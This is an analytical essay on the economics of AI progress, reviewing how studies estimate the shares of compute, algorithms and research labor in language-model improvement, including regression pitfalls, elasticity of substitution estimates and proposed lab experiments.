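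## Estimating weights from records of trained models

An analyst can also estimate weights without prices. Researchers have collected the training compute, release dates and test scores of hundreds of models, and these records contain evidence of how much scores rise with compute. Economists do the same with records of firms when they don't trust factor shares, and call it estimating a production function.

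The usual tool is a regression, which finds the equation of a given form that best fits the records:

I = constant + w × ln T + v × ln D + r × t + error

Here I is a model's score, T its training compute, D its data and t its release date in years. If two models came out in the same month and one used ten times the compute, the gap between their scores is evidence about w, the compute weight. If two models used the same inputs but came out a year apart, the gap is evidence about r, the yearly change in score that the inputs don't explain and that is attributed to algorithmic progress. A year of this progress is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(r/w). Some studies leave out D, which avoids counting tokens in both T and D.

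### Image classifiers and early language models

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted an equation of this kind to image classifiers. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the same approach to language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered test results for more than 400 models, about 231 of which came with all the information they needed. Their measure of output was the loss on three standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let both of its terms shrink over time:

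L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)

Dividing a by α gives the yearly growth in effective parameters, meaning how much larger an older model would have to be to match a newer one. Dividing b by β gives the same for data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell 2.7-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). Other researchers usually round this to threefold. The figure includes better training text as well as better algorithms, since the equation doesn't separate the two.

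### Dividing a gain between its causes

Both studies also estimated how much of the total improvement came from each cause. In a nonlinear equation, the answer depends on which cause is added first. Suppose a model's error starts at 100, more compute halves it, and better algorithms cut it by a fifth. Together they bring it to 40. If compute comes first, it removes 50 points and algorithms remove 10. If algorithms come first, they remove 20 and compute removes 40.

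Shapley attribution, a method from game theory for dividing joint winnings, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of adding the causes. In the example, compute gets 45 of the 60 points, or 75%, and algorithms get 15. Ho and colleagues applied this method to four causes in comparisons between pairs of well-known models. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, are older designs that process text one word at a time, and transformers are the design behind today's language models.

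| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

One estimate is that 60–95% of the gains came from compute, counting parameters and data together as compute, and 5–40% from algorithms. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 30–55% of the gains to compute. They judged algorithms about as important as compute overall, and more important in the early years.

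These percentages differ from input weights because an input's share of a gain depends on how much the input grew as well as on its weight. In the language-model equation, doubling algorithmic efficiency helps about as much as doubling compute. Compute accounts for most of the gain because it grew roughly a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for algorithmic efficiency. If compute had stopped growing in 2018, its share of later gains would be zero, even though its weight would be the same.

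### Newer models and the people who use them

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The regression predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The score is corrected for guessing and converted to log-odds, the logarithm of the fraction right divided by the fraction wrong. The equation has a term for compute, a separate constant for each of three periods, and a separate constant for each major developer.

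In a regression with a constant for each developer, ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Moving from the first period to the last raises them by 0.69 with compute and developer held constant. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.88 powers of ten, or 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the residual gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year. This residual covers only methods that spread across the industry, because the developer constants absorb each company's lasting advantages.

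Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They estimate 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. These are shares of each model's level of performance, but growth accounting uses shares of the change between models. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and compute alone accounts for a rise of 2.9. The remainder is negative, as if methods had become about three times less efficient.

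That result depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the weight stayed the same, the residual would be about a 3.3-fold gain. Mertens and colleagues also repeat the analysis without such estimates, which makes DeepSeek V3 the best model of the last period. The total they print for that comparison doesn't match its parts, but the two models' scores imply a rise of 1.84. Compute still explains most of that rise (1.5, or about 80%), and the residual is a 2.7-fold gain instead of negative.

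Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured the time people took to complete tasks instead of using benchmark scores. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, such as revising a report, with one of 13 models or with none. Using a model released one year later was associated with about 8% less time on the task. In a separate regression, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 6% less time.

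Compute grew about sixfold a year, which accounts for 4.8 points of a yearly gain of 8.3. Subtracting this from the total left Merali with a residual of 3.5 points. Most of the paper gives the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithmic progress, but the discussion gives 58% and 42%. The published coefficients support the figures in the discussion.

Neither version is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the compute coefficient includes zero, and compute's share could be anywhere from about −50% to 170% even if the yearly trend is exactly right. The compute regression also leaves out release dates, so if newer models tend to have more compute, the coefficient includes some of the effect of better methods. The date regression includes people who worked without AI, entered as month zero, but the compute regression excludes them. Part of the yearly trend may therefore be the benefit of having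 any model at all, which the subtraction would count as algorithmic progress. These errors have opposite effects, so the 44% could be too high or too low.

The experiment also gives compute a different weight depending on which output is measured. On writing and analysis tasks, ten times the compute raised the grade of a model working alone by about half a point on a seven-point scale. It had no measurable effect on the grades of people working with the models.

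| Study | Records | Yearly residual, as a multiple of training compute | Credited to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5 | 30–55% of the gain |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 60–95% of the gain, including data |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2022–2025 | 3.5 | 77–88% of frontier performance |
| Merali | People using 13 models | 3.8 | 56% of the time saved |

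The residuals look surprisingly similar for such different outputs (the last two follow from the published coefficients). They would be more reassuring if the compute weights behind them were reliable, but a regression across models can get those weights wrong in ways that its confidence intervals don't reflect.

### When compute and time rise together

Suppose every lab increased its training compute at exactly the same rate, 4.5-fold a year. Then ln T rises by 1.5 each year, and the equation (leaving out data) becomes

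I = constant + (1.5 × w + r) × t

The records now contain a single slope, 1.5w + r. If scores rise by 15 points a year, every row below fits them equally well:

| Compute weight, points per log unit | Explained by compute, points | Residual, points | Residual, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 6.5 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

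Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

In practice, compute and release date aren't perfectly correlated. Some developers release small models late, and a few trained unusually large ones early. The weight w can be estimated only from these exceptions. If the correlation between compute and release date is 0.9, the standard error of the compute weight is 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation, and at 0.99 it is about seven times. These models may also be unusual in other ways. For example, a small model released in 2025 may have been trained on the outputs of a much larger one, whose training compute doesn't appear in the small model's record.

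Ho and colleagues acknowledge that labs introduced better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. They tested around 90 versions of their equation on models they had left out of the fit. The version they chose explains about 91% of the variation in those models' performance. Several others do almost as well but give different estimates of algorithmic progress, so an equation can predict performance well without showing how much each input contributed. Across the ten best versions, the 95% interval for the halving time runs from 1.5 to 17.6 months, which corresponds to between about 250-fold and 1.6-fold progress a year.

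Mertens and colleagues have better data for this purpose. The models they studied came out within two and a half years, and those at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. Because compute varied so much over such a short time, the date is a weaker proxy for it. When they replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth trend, the shares of variation credited to each cause hardly changed. Collinearity is therefore probably not their main problem.

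### When better labs buy more compute

Labs may choose how much compute to use based partly on how good their methods are. A lab with an excellent training recipe can attract more investment and expect more revenue from a large run. Its models then score highly because of both the recipe and the compute, but the regression includes only the compute. The economists Jacob Marschak and William Andrews described this problem, now called simultaneity bias, for ordinary firms in 1944.

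Write a model's score as w × ln T + u, where u is the quality of the lab's methods, and remove the time trend from both ln T and u. In a large sample the regression gives

estimated weight = w + Cov(ln T, u) / Var(ln T)

The last term is the bias, which equals the correlation between compute and methods times the standard deviation of u, divided by the standard deviation of ln T. If better labs use more compute, the bias is positive, and the residual is too low by the bias times the yearly growth of ln T.

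Suppose the true weight is 5 points per log unit. Across labs, the standard deviation is 3 points for the effect of methods and 1.2 for log compute, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. The bias is then 0.5 × 3 / 1.2, or 1.25, so the regression gives a weight of 6.25. If scores rise by 15 points and compute grows 4.5-fold in a year, the true residual is 4.5-fold, but the estimate is 2.4-fold. A correlation of −0.5 would give a weight of 3.75 and an estimate of 12-fold.

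A negative correlation is plausible, since a lab that is short of chips has more reason to economize on them. The evidence on its sign is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues get a compute weight of 6.5 from a regression across models, while comparisons within Meta's model families give about 4.0, a gap in the direction Marschak and Andrews would predict. However, Mertens and colleagues find that developers of larger models are, if anything, less efficient, though the relationship isn't statistically significant. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for correlations between compute and measured efficiency could cut the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten, whereas the textbook correction would raise it.

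One remedy is to include a constant for each lab, as the regression by Mertens and colleagues does. The compute weight then depends on comparisons between a lab's own models, and any fixed advantage of that lab no longer affects it. These advantages seem to be large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models did as well as a small developer's would with 60 times the compute, and DeepSeek's as well as a small developer's would with 2.3 times. The estimates are much less precise for some of the leading frontier labs. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, with a 95% interval from 0.2-fold to more than 500-fold.

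Developer constants don't help if a lab improves its methods and then spends more on the next model. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such improvements end up in the part of performance they attribute to individual models. That part is substantial. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute than those at the 10th. Developer constants also make errors in the compute figures more damaging, because they remove the large differences between labs and leave the smaller ones within each lab, where errors make up more of the variation. If the errors are random, they push the compute weight towards zero and the residual up.

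Comparing models within a family is a stricter version of the same idea. A lab often trains several sizes at once with the same recipe, so their dates and methods don't differ much. The resulting weight is more believable, but it describes only that recipe. If every size trains on the same text, the weight measures the effect of adding parameters alone rather than increasing parameters and data together.

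Economists who study firms have another remedy, called a control function. They find a decision that managers base on their firm's productivity, such as how much to invest, and use it in the regression as a proxy for productivity, which the economists can't observe. For AI, that decision might be how much a lab spends on experiments before a large training run. The approach works only if labs with equally good methods and the same existing resources spend the same amount. This condition fails if one lab spends more because its investors are generous, and outsiders rarely have the spending data.

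### When a method's value depends on scale

A controlled experiment avoids both problems, because the experimenter chooses the compute and the method separately. Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of small language model (at most 29 million parameters): an LSTM, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without several improvements made since 2017. They trained each at several sizes and compared how much compute each kind needed to reach the same loss.

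The modern transformer's advantage over the retro version stayed about the same at every size tested, but its advantage over the LSTM grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. If the trend continues, the gap is about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. They estimate a further 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data, and 2.6-fold from improvements that work equally well at every scale. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from transformers and the Chinchilla rule, whose value depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the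 total could be only 20-fold.

The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain. The experiments used far less compute than 10²² operations, so a small error in the measured slopes becomes a large one in the extrapolation. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. But the gain grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments, which is enough to show that the gain from a new method can depend on compute. Ho and colleagues had reason to suspect this too. They warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and that some innovations may do little for small models.

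When a new method gains more from added compute than the old one did, there is no single correct weight to find, which is a more serious problem than a biased weight. Suppose the old method scores 1 point for each tenfold increase in compute and the new one scores 1.5. Last year a lab trained the old method with 10² units of compute and scored 2. This year it trains the new method with 10⁴ units and scores 6.

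With the old method's weight, compute explains 2 of the 4 points gained, and the residual of 2 points is equivalent to 100 times the compute. With the new method's weight, compute explains 3 points, and the residual of 1 point is equivalent to 4.6 times the compute. Both calculations are correct, because the residual depends on which level of capability the analyst has in mind. The new method needs a hundredth of the compute that the old one would to score 6, and 1/4.6 as much to score 2.

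The growth rate of the residual also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the model processes each token. The models differ only in compute, which increases from one to the next. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Regressions across models have trouble detecting changes in the compute weight over time. Mertens and colleagues tested for a change between periods and found increases of 0.13 and 0.16 on a base of 0.64, neither statistically significant. The estimates are so uncertain that the test can't rule out a rise of more than 80%.

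The estimated weight on compute differs greatly by model size. Among major developers, ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 1.10 for smaller models and by 0.47 for larger ones. Using each group's own weight to convert its gain over time into equivalent compute gives a residual of 1.7-fold for small models and about 50-fold for large ones over the same 1.6 years. The gap may partly reflect poor compute figures for the largest models, since random errors in those figures would lower their weight and inflate their residual. Still, the 7.5-fold figure for the full sample is an average over models that may have little in common.

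This matters for forecasts because measured algorithmic progress would slow if labs could no longer buy more chips, even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace. Cunningham and colleagues note that a dependence on scale also breaks the link between the weight on compute and the weight on algorithmic efficiency, so dividing the residual by the compute weight may no longer give the growth in efficiency.

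Research productivity is also harder to judge when the benefit of an innovation depends on scale. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but these estimates suggest that its advantage kept growing as labs trained larger models. An account that treats each year's residual as that year's research output would credit researchers in 2023 with gains that came from training transformers with more compute.

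## Estimating how research labor and compute combine

Records of trained models contain little evidence about the relative weights of labor and compute in research, because they rarely list how many people worked on a model or how many failed experiments came before it. Economists have had to use other records, such as lab headcounts and author lists from published papers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on AI labs to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. This elasticity determines how the weights change when the mix of inputs changes. When an input gets cheaper, its share of spending and its weight rise if the elasticity is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

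### Two ways to count compute

Whitfill and Wu describe research effort with a CES function of research compute K and headcount H. They assume that each lab reaches its chosen level of effort as cheaply as possible. The cheapest mix then satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is pay, r is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, the lab uses σ% more compute per person. The slope of a regression of ln(K/H) on ln(w/r) is therefore an estimate of σ.

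Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 firm-years, though these ranges add up to 25. With a separate constant for each lab, the slope is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

But a lab that trains bigger models may also need bigger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

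E = x × K/T

Here T is the compute used for training released models, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. An experiment costs r × T/x, so the cheapest mix becomes

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

Adding training compute to the regression lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative elasticity of substitution is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements, so more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

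A hypothetical lab shows how much difference one definition can make. Suppose its research compute and training compute both grow 1,000-fold, its staff grows tenfold, pay stays flat and the price of compute falls tenfold. Compute per person has then risen 100-fold and the price of labor relative to compute has risen tenfold, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2.

We can instead count experiments. The lab can run only as many as before, so experiments per person have fallen tenfold. Each experiment uses 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. The relative price of experiments rose 100-fold while their relative quantity fell tenfold, which implies that σ is 0.5.

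Spending on compute rose tenfold relative to spending on staff under both definitions. Under the first, compute was getting cheaper, so the rise is what one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. Under the second, compute was getting more expensive, and the lab spent more on it because it could not easily do without it.

### Labor's weight as compute gets cheaper

This example uses the 30% labor weight that seemed a fair starting point for Anthropic and assumes that the price of compute halves while pay stays the same. The table uses an elasticity of 2.58 for compute, from Whitfill and Wu, and one just above zero for experiments.

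| Change | Labor's weight, substitutes | Labor's weight, complements |
|---|---|---|
| Compute price halves, training runs stay the same size | 13% | 46% |
| Compute price halves, training runs grow 4.5-fold | 13% | 16% |

The two versions nearly agree when training runs keep growing, because experiments then get more expensive even as compute gets cheaper. They disagree sharply if training runs stop growing. Almost all past data come from years when training runs grew rapidly, so they are a poor guide to which version is right.

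The same disagreement affects forecasts in which AI systems do the work of researchers. In these forecasts, labor multiplies while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, labor's weight then rises toward 100% and research effort can keep growing. If it is below 1, labor's weight falls toward zero and the fixed compute limits how far research effort can grow. Whitfill and Wu made their estimates mainly to address this question.

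Neither estimate is an independent check on cost shares. The equation comes from assuming that labs minimize costs, so the fitted function reproduces each lab's spending ratio as the ratio of its input weights, apart from the regression error. If a lab can't get enough chips, or can't absorb new staff, that distorts the estimated elasticity as well as the cost shares. (The forum dispute over a ninefold gap between spending and guessed elasticities was about this assumption.)

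### One third for every lab and year

Much of the data is guesswork, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. For some labs and years, they inferred pay from job postings and salary websites, assuming that salary is a constant 40% of total pay. If stock made up a growing share of pay, labor's relative price rose more than they estimated. In the invented lab, if total pay had tripled, the first estimate would fall from 2 to about 1.4.

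Research compute is the weakest variable. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every lab in every year, so their measure of research compute is training compute divided by three. The first regression therefore measures how training compute per employee moved with relative prices. Labs had reasons besides relative prices to train bigger models, such as better products and more investment.

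The assumption does more damage to the second regression. If K is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in any lab, except through x. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. Moving it to one side leaves

ln H = −σ × ln(w/r) + s × ln T + constant

where s is whatever slope fits best. An estimate of −0.10 therefore means that headcount barely responded to relative prices once training compute was taken into account. It contains no separate information about how many experiments the labs ran. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per person, but that is unimpressive when the same compute series is on both sides.

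A constant error in the ratio of research compute to final training compute would not affect the estimated elasticity, because each lab's constant would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over time could. If the invented lab's research compute had grown 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, its spending on research compute would have grown as fast as its spending on staff, and both definitions would give an elasticity of 1. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that OpenAI's experimental compute in 2024 was about nine times its final training compute, rather than a third of it. This much uncertainty about one lab in one year makes it hard to trust the assumption that the ratio has been constant since 2014.

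Whitfill and Wu also vary the sample and the method:

| Version | Elasticity with compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and their main estimate is above it. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't rule out complements either. The gap between the columns varies less than the figures in the first column, but this is weak reassurance because every version in the table uses the same ratio of one third.

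### Why one time series cannot settle it

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, showed that one smooth series of prices and quantities cannot separate a production function's elasticity of substitution from technical change that favors one input. Even perfect data on a single lab would leave this problem. Diamond and colleagues had presented an earlier version of the result in 1965.

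Suppose a unit of compute has research productivity a, a researcher has productivity b, and both can change. The cheapest mix then satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) × ln(a/b) + constant

Economists can observe K, H, w and r, but not a/b. Every row below is consistent with the invented lab's data, in which compute per person rose 100-fold while the price of labor relative to compute rose tenfold.

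| Elasticity of substitution | Change in compute's productivity relative to researchers' |
|---|---|
| 3 | Falls 3.2-fold |
| 2 | None |
| 1.5 | Rises 10-fold |
| 0.5 | Falls 1,000-fold |

The last row is the near-frontier version. Dividing research compute by training compute means assuming that a unit of research compute becomes 1,000 times less useful when training runs grow 1,000-fold. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates illustrate the theorem well because each depends on a different assumption about a/b.

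In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) compare the problem to estimating a demand curve. If prices and quantities both change, an economist can't tell from those data alone whether supply or demand has shifted. A common response is to assume that a/b follows a steady time trend and include the trend in the regression. Grossman and Oberfield object that this assumes the problem away. The trend can also absorb the long-run response to prices, leaving only the smaller short-run response. Training compute has grown so steadily that including it in the regression may have a similar effect.

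Data on several labs could help if prices moved differently for each lab and methods didn't. In practice, chips got cheaper for all four labs at once, and new methods spread between them. Economists therefore need an instrument, something that changes relative prices but has no other connection to the technology. Whitfill and Wu try the local wage for skilled workers. It predicts relative prices very well at first, with an F-statistic (a measure of the instrument's strength) of 125, but the F-statistic drops to 9.9, just below the usual minimum of 10, once they include training compute. Much of the apparent strength probably came from wages and compute prices both following a trend.

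Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, use simulated data to find conditions under which one can estimate both the elasticity and the bias of technical change. They fit the production function together with the equations for the cheapest mix of inputs. Applying this approach to AI research would require a yearly measure of each lab's algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and Wu's regressions do not use.

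Economists still disagree about the elasticity of substitution between ordinary capital and labor, which are much easier to measure than research labor and compute. Grossman and Oberfield describe estimates above 1 from comparisons across countries, and others slightly below 1 from similar methods with different data. Studies that use local wage differences between US manufacturing plants give 0.3 to 0.5 for a single plant. The elasticity for a whole sector can be higher, because plants that use the cheaper input intensively also grow faster. The same effect could make an estimate for one AI lab differ from one for the industry.

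### Weights from published research

A regression on research output doesn't have to assume that anyone minimizes costs. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, ran one on 136 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021. They measured each model's improvement over the baseline models used in contemporary papers as the increase in log-odds, so going from 90% to 95% accuracy counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. They related this improvement to the model's computing cost and its authors' human capital, comparing models from the same period.

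To measure human capital, Besiroglu and colleagues trained a second model, a neural network, on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' track records and institutions. The network compressed the information about each team into a single number, which became the measure of human capital. The network predicted these outcomes far better than simple counts of the authors' past papers or citations did.

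In the combined sample, 1% more compute goes with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30%. Dividing compute's elasticity by the sum of the two gives compute a weight of 34% to 37%. Across all the regressions, compute's weight ranges from 29% to 44%, so labor's is 56% to 71%, well above the 30% suggested for Anthropic. Compute's weight is still much higher than capital's share of research spending in most US science and engineering, where that share is generally below 20%.

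In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) borrowed their weights from ordinary research, giving computing capital 0.20 and AI workers 0.80 based on the payroll share of US research organizations. These weights fit long-run growth in papers and patents fairly well, since computing power has doubled about every two years and those outputs about every ten. But benchmark performance has doubled every 2.5 to 3 years on their index. As a possible explanation, they suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, which their compute series doesn't capture. Borrowing the weights also assumes that AI labs combine people and machines as other research organizations do, which is itself in question.

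The estimates from computer vision are better evidence, but Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit. Citations can't show how their index scales with true human capital. If true human capital is the square of the index, its elasticity halves, and compute's weight in their simplest combined regression rises from 34% to 51%. If it is the square root, compute's weight falls to 21%.

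There are other reasons not to apply these weights to a frontier lab. The compute figures cover published models and leave out failed experiments. Labeled images were also plentiful, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that compute may be less useful where data is scarce.

They also estimate the elasticity of substitution and get values tightly clustered around 1, unlike both of Whitfill and Wu's results. But their formula is an approximation that works best when the elasticity is near 1, so it is not well suited to detecting strong complements or substitutes. The papers also compare teams working at about the same time, so they can't show what would happen to a lab that multiplied its staff without buying chips.

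### Asking the people who do the work

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about almost exactly that case. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, research labor would be 900 times larger, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent pace. The interviewees' estimates imply that AI progress would be roughly 2 to 20 times faster.

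If the pace of progress is proportional to labor raised to a constant power, those answers imply a power between ln 2 / ln 900 and ln 20 / ln 900, or 0.10 to 0.44. Doubling research labor would then speed up progress by 7% to 36%. These powers reflect both labor's weight in research effort and the return to research. To isolate labor's weight, the interviewers would also have had to ask how much 900 times the compute would speed up progress.

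The average effect over a 900-fold increase may also differ greatly from the effect of the next hire. If labor and compute are complements, the first doubling of staff helps much more than the last, so labor's weight today could be higher than these powers suggest. A colleague who thinks 30 times faster also isn't the same as 30 colleagues, who have to divide up the work and keep each other informed.

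Most of the researchers said the main bottleneck was the time and compute needed for experiments. One said experiments were already waiting for compute. They disagreed about how far extra labor could relieve this bottleneck. One expected a tenfold speedup of experiments from running them at smaller scales wherever possible, another only 5%. Some methods work only on large models, which limits what researchers can learn from small experiments. The disagreement is essentially about x in Whitfill and Wu's second version, and whether x could rise if researchers had more time to design experiments.

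Forethought acknowledges that the sample, five people from the interviewers' own networks, is small and probably unrepresentative. The interviews also predate the heavy use of coding agents in labs. They are mainly useful for showing which questions a larger survey should ask.

The survey of managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose could also reveal how the inputs combine, because one of its questions is about doubling both. In the earlier example, managers expected 1.3 times the progress from twice the researchers and 1.2 times from twice the compute. With an elasticity of 1, doubling both should give 1.3 × 1.2, or 1.56 times. With a CES function for research effort and a constant return to research, the answers translate as follows:

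| Progress with both inputs doubled | Implied elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| 1.56 times | 1 |
| 1.8 times | 0.4 |

An answer of 1.5 implies that the inputs are strong substitutes, while 1.8 implies that they are strong complements. Few managers could reliably tell these two cases apart, so a survey is more likely to produce useful weights than a useful elasticity. The first two answers are nearly enough to estimate the weights, since the labor weight calculated earlier falls only from 59% to 57% if the elasticity is 0.4 instead of 1.

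The questions would also have to specify whether the lab's training runs stay the same size, because a manager who expects larger models might want twice the compute just to run the same number of useful experiments.

### Randomizing staff and compute

An experiment could measure the weights without relying on prices or opinions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute. Some teams would get the usual amounts, some twice the staff, some twice the compute, and some twice as much of both. Random assignment would keep the best teams from systematically getting the most compute. Whitfill and Wu also hope to run randomized trials to estimate the elasticity.

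Cunningham and colleagues warn that this would be expensive, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose chance and talent make teams' progress vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 log units (an invented but modest figure). A lab would need about 57 teams with the usual staff and 57 with twice as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling staff multiplies progress by 1.3. It would need about 1,500 teams, more than any lab could spare, to tell whether doubling both staff and compute multiplies progress by 1.8 or by 1.56.

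Cunningham and colleagues point out that using AI agents in place of people would be cheaper. A lab could give many copies of one agent the same research problem and vary the number of agents and the compute for their experiments. Identical agents would also vary less than human teams, so the lab would need fewer trials. This would measure the weight of AI labor relative to experimental compute. Internal inference compute, which the agents run on, is the research input with the least public data.

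The result would carry over to human researchers only if they and the agents use experiments similarly. An agent that writes code quickly but chooses experiments badly could make compute look more important than it is for an experienced team. Short trials on small models would also miss methods that work only at scale. To test whether experiments must grow as frontier models do, a lab would also have to vary the size of the target model, and it would be least able to repeat trials on the largest models.

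## Assuming fixed Cobb-Douglas weights

Forecasters can't wait for labs to run trials with hundreds of teams. Many choose a production function, fill in plausible weights and keep them fixed. The usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas function. For research effort R, researchers L and experimental compute E, it is

R = B × L^a × E^(1 − a)

where B is a constant. Taking logarithms gives

g(R) = a × g(L) + (1 − a) × g(E)

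Labor's weight is a in every year, whether the lab has ten chips per researcher or ten thousand.

This has a consequence for budgets. If a lab minimizes costs, its cost shares equal its weights. With pay W and a compute price p, this means

(W × L) / (p × E) = a / (1 − a)

The right side contains no prices, so the lab always spends the same share of its budget on staff. If the price of compute halves, the lab buys twice as much of it per researcher, so the elasticity of substitution is 1. This can't yet be tested against published budgets, because the figures for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026 cover different things.

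A Cobb-Douglas function also gives zero output if any input is zero. That is reasonable for researchers and chips, at least so far, but not for internal inference compute, because labs did research for years before their models could help with it. An account that gives internal inference a fixed weight of 0.1 puts research effort in those years at zero. It also treats any 100-fold rise in internal inference as a 1.6-fold increase in effort, whether the rise starts from almost nothing or from a large base.

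The CES function relaxes the assumption of fixed weights:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and L and E are multiples of their amounts in a base year. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Labor's weight is

a × L^ρ / [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]

which equals a only when the mix of inputs is the same as in the base year. If compute then grows faster than staff, labor's weight rises when σ is below 1 and falls when it is above 1.

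### Weights in AI forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, wanted to know how METR's time horizon would respond if labs expanded their compute more slowly. In their main model, the growth of algorithmic efficiency A depends on experimental compute alone:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent on A allows ideas to get harder to find. If compute keeps growing steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E, so λ/β is the return to research. Whitfill and colleagues give labor a weight of zero because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and because it simplifies the equations.

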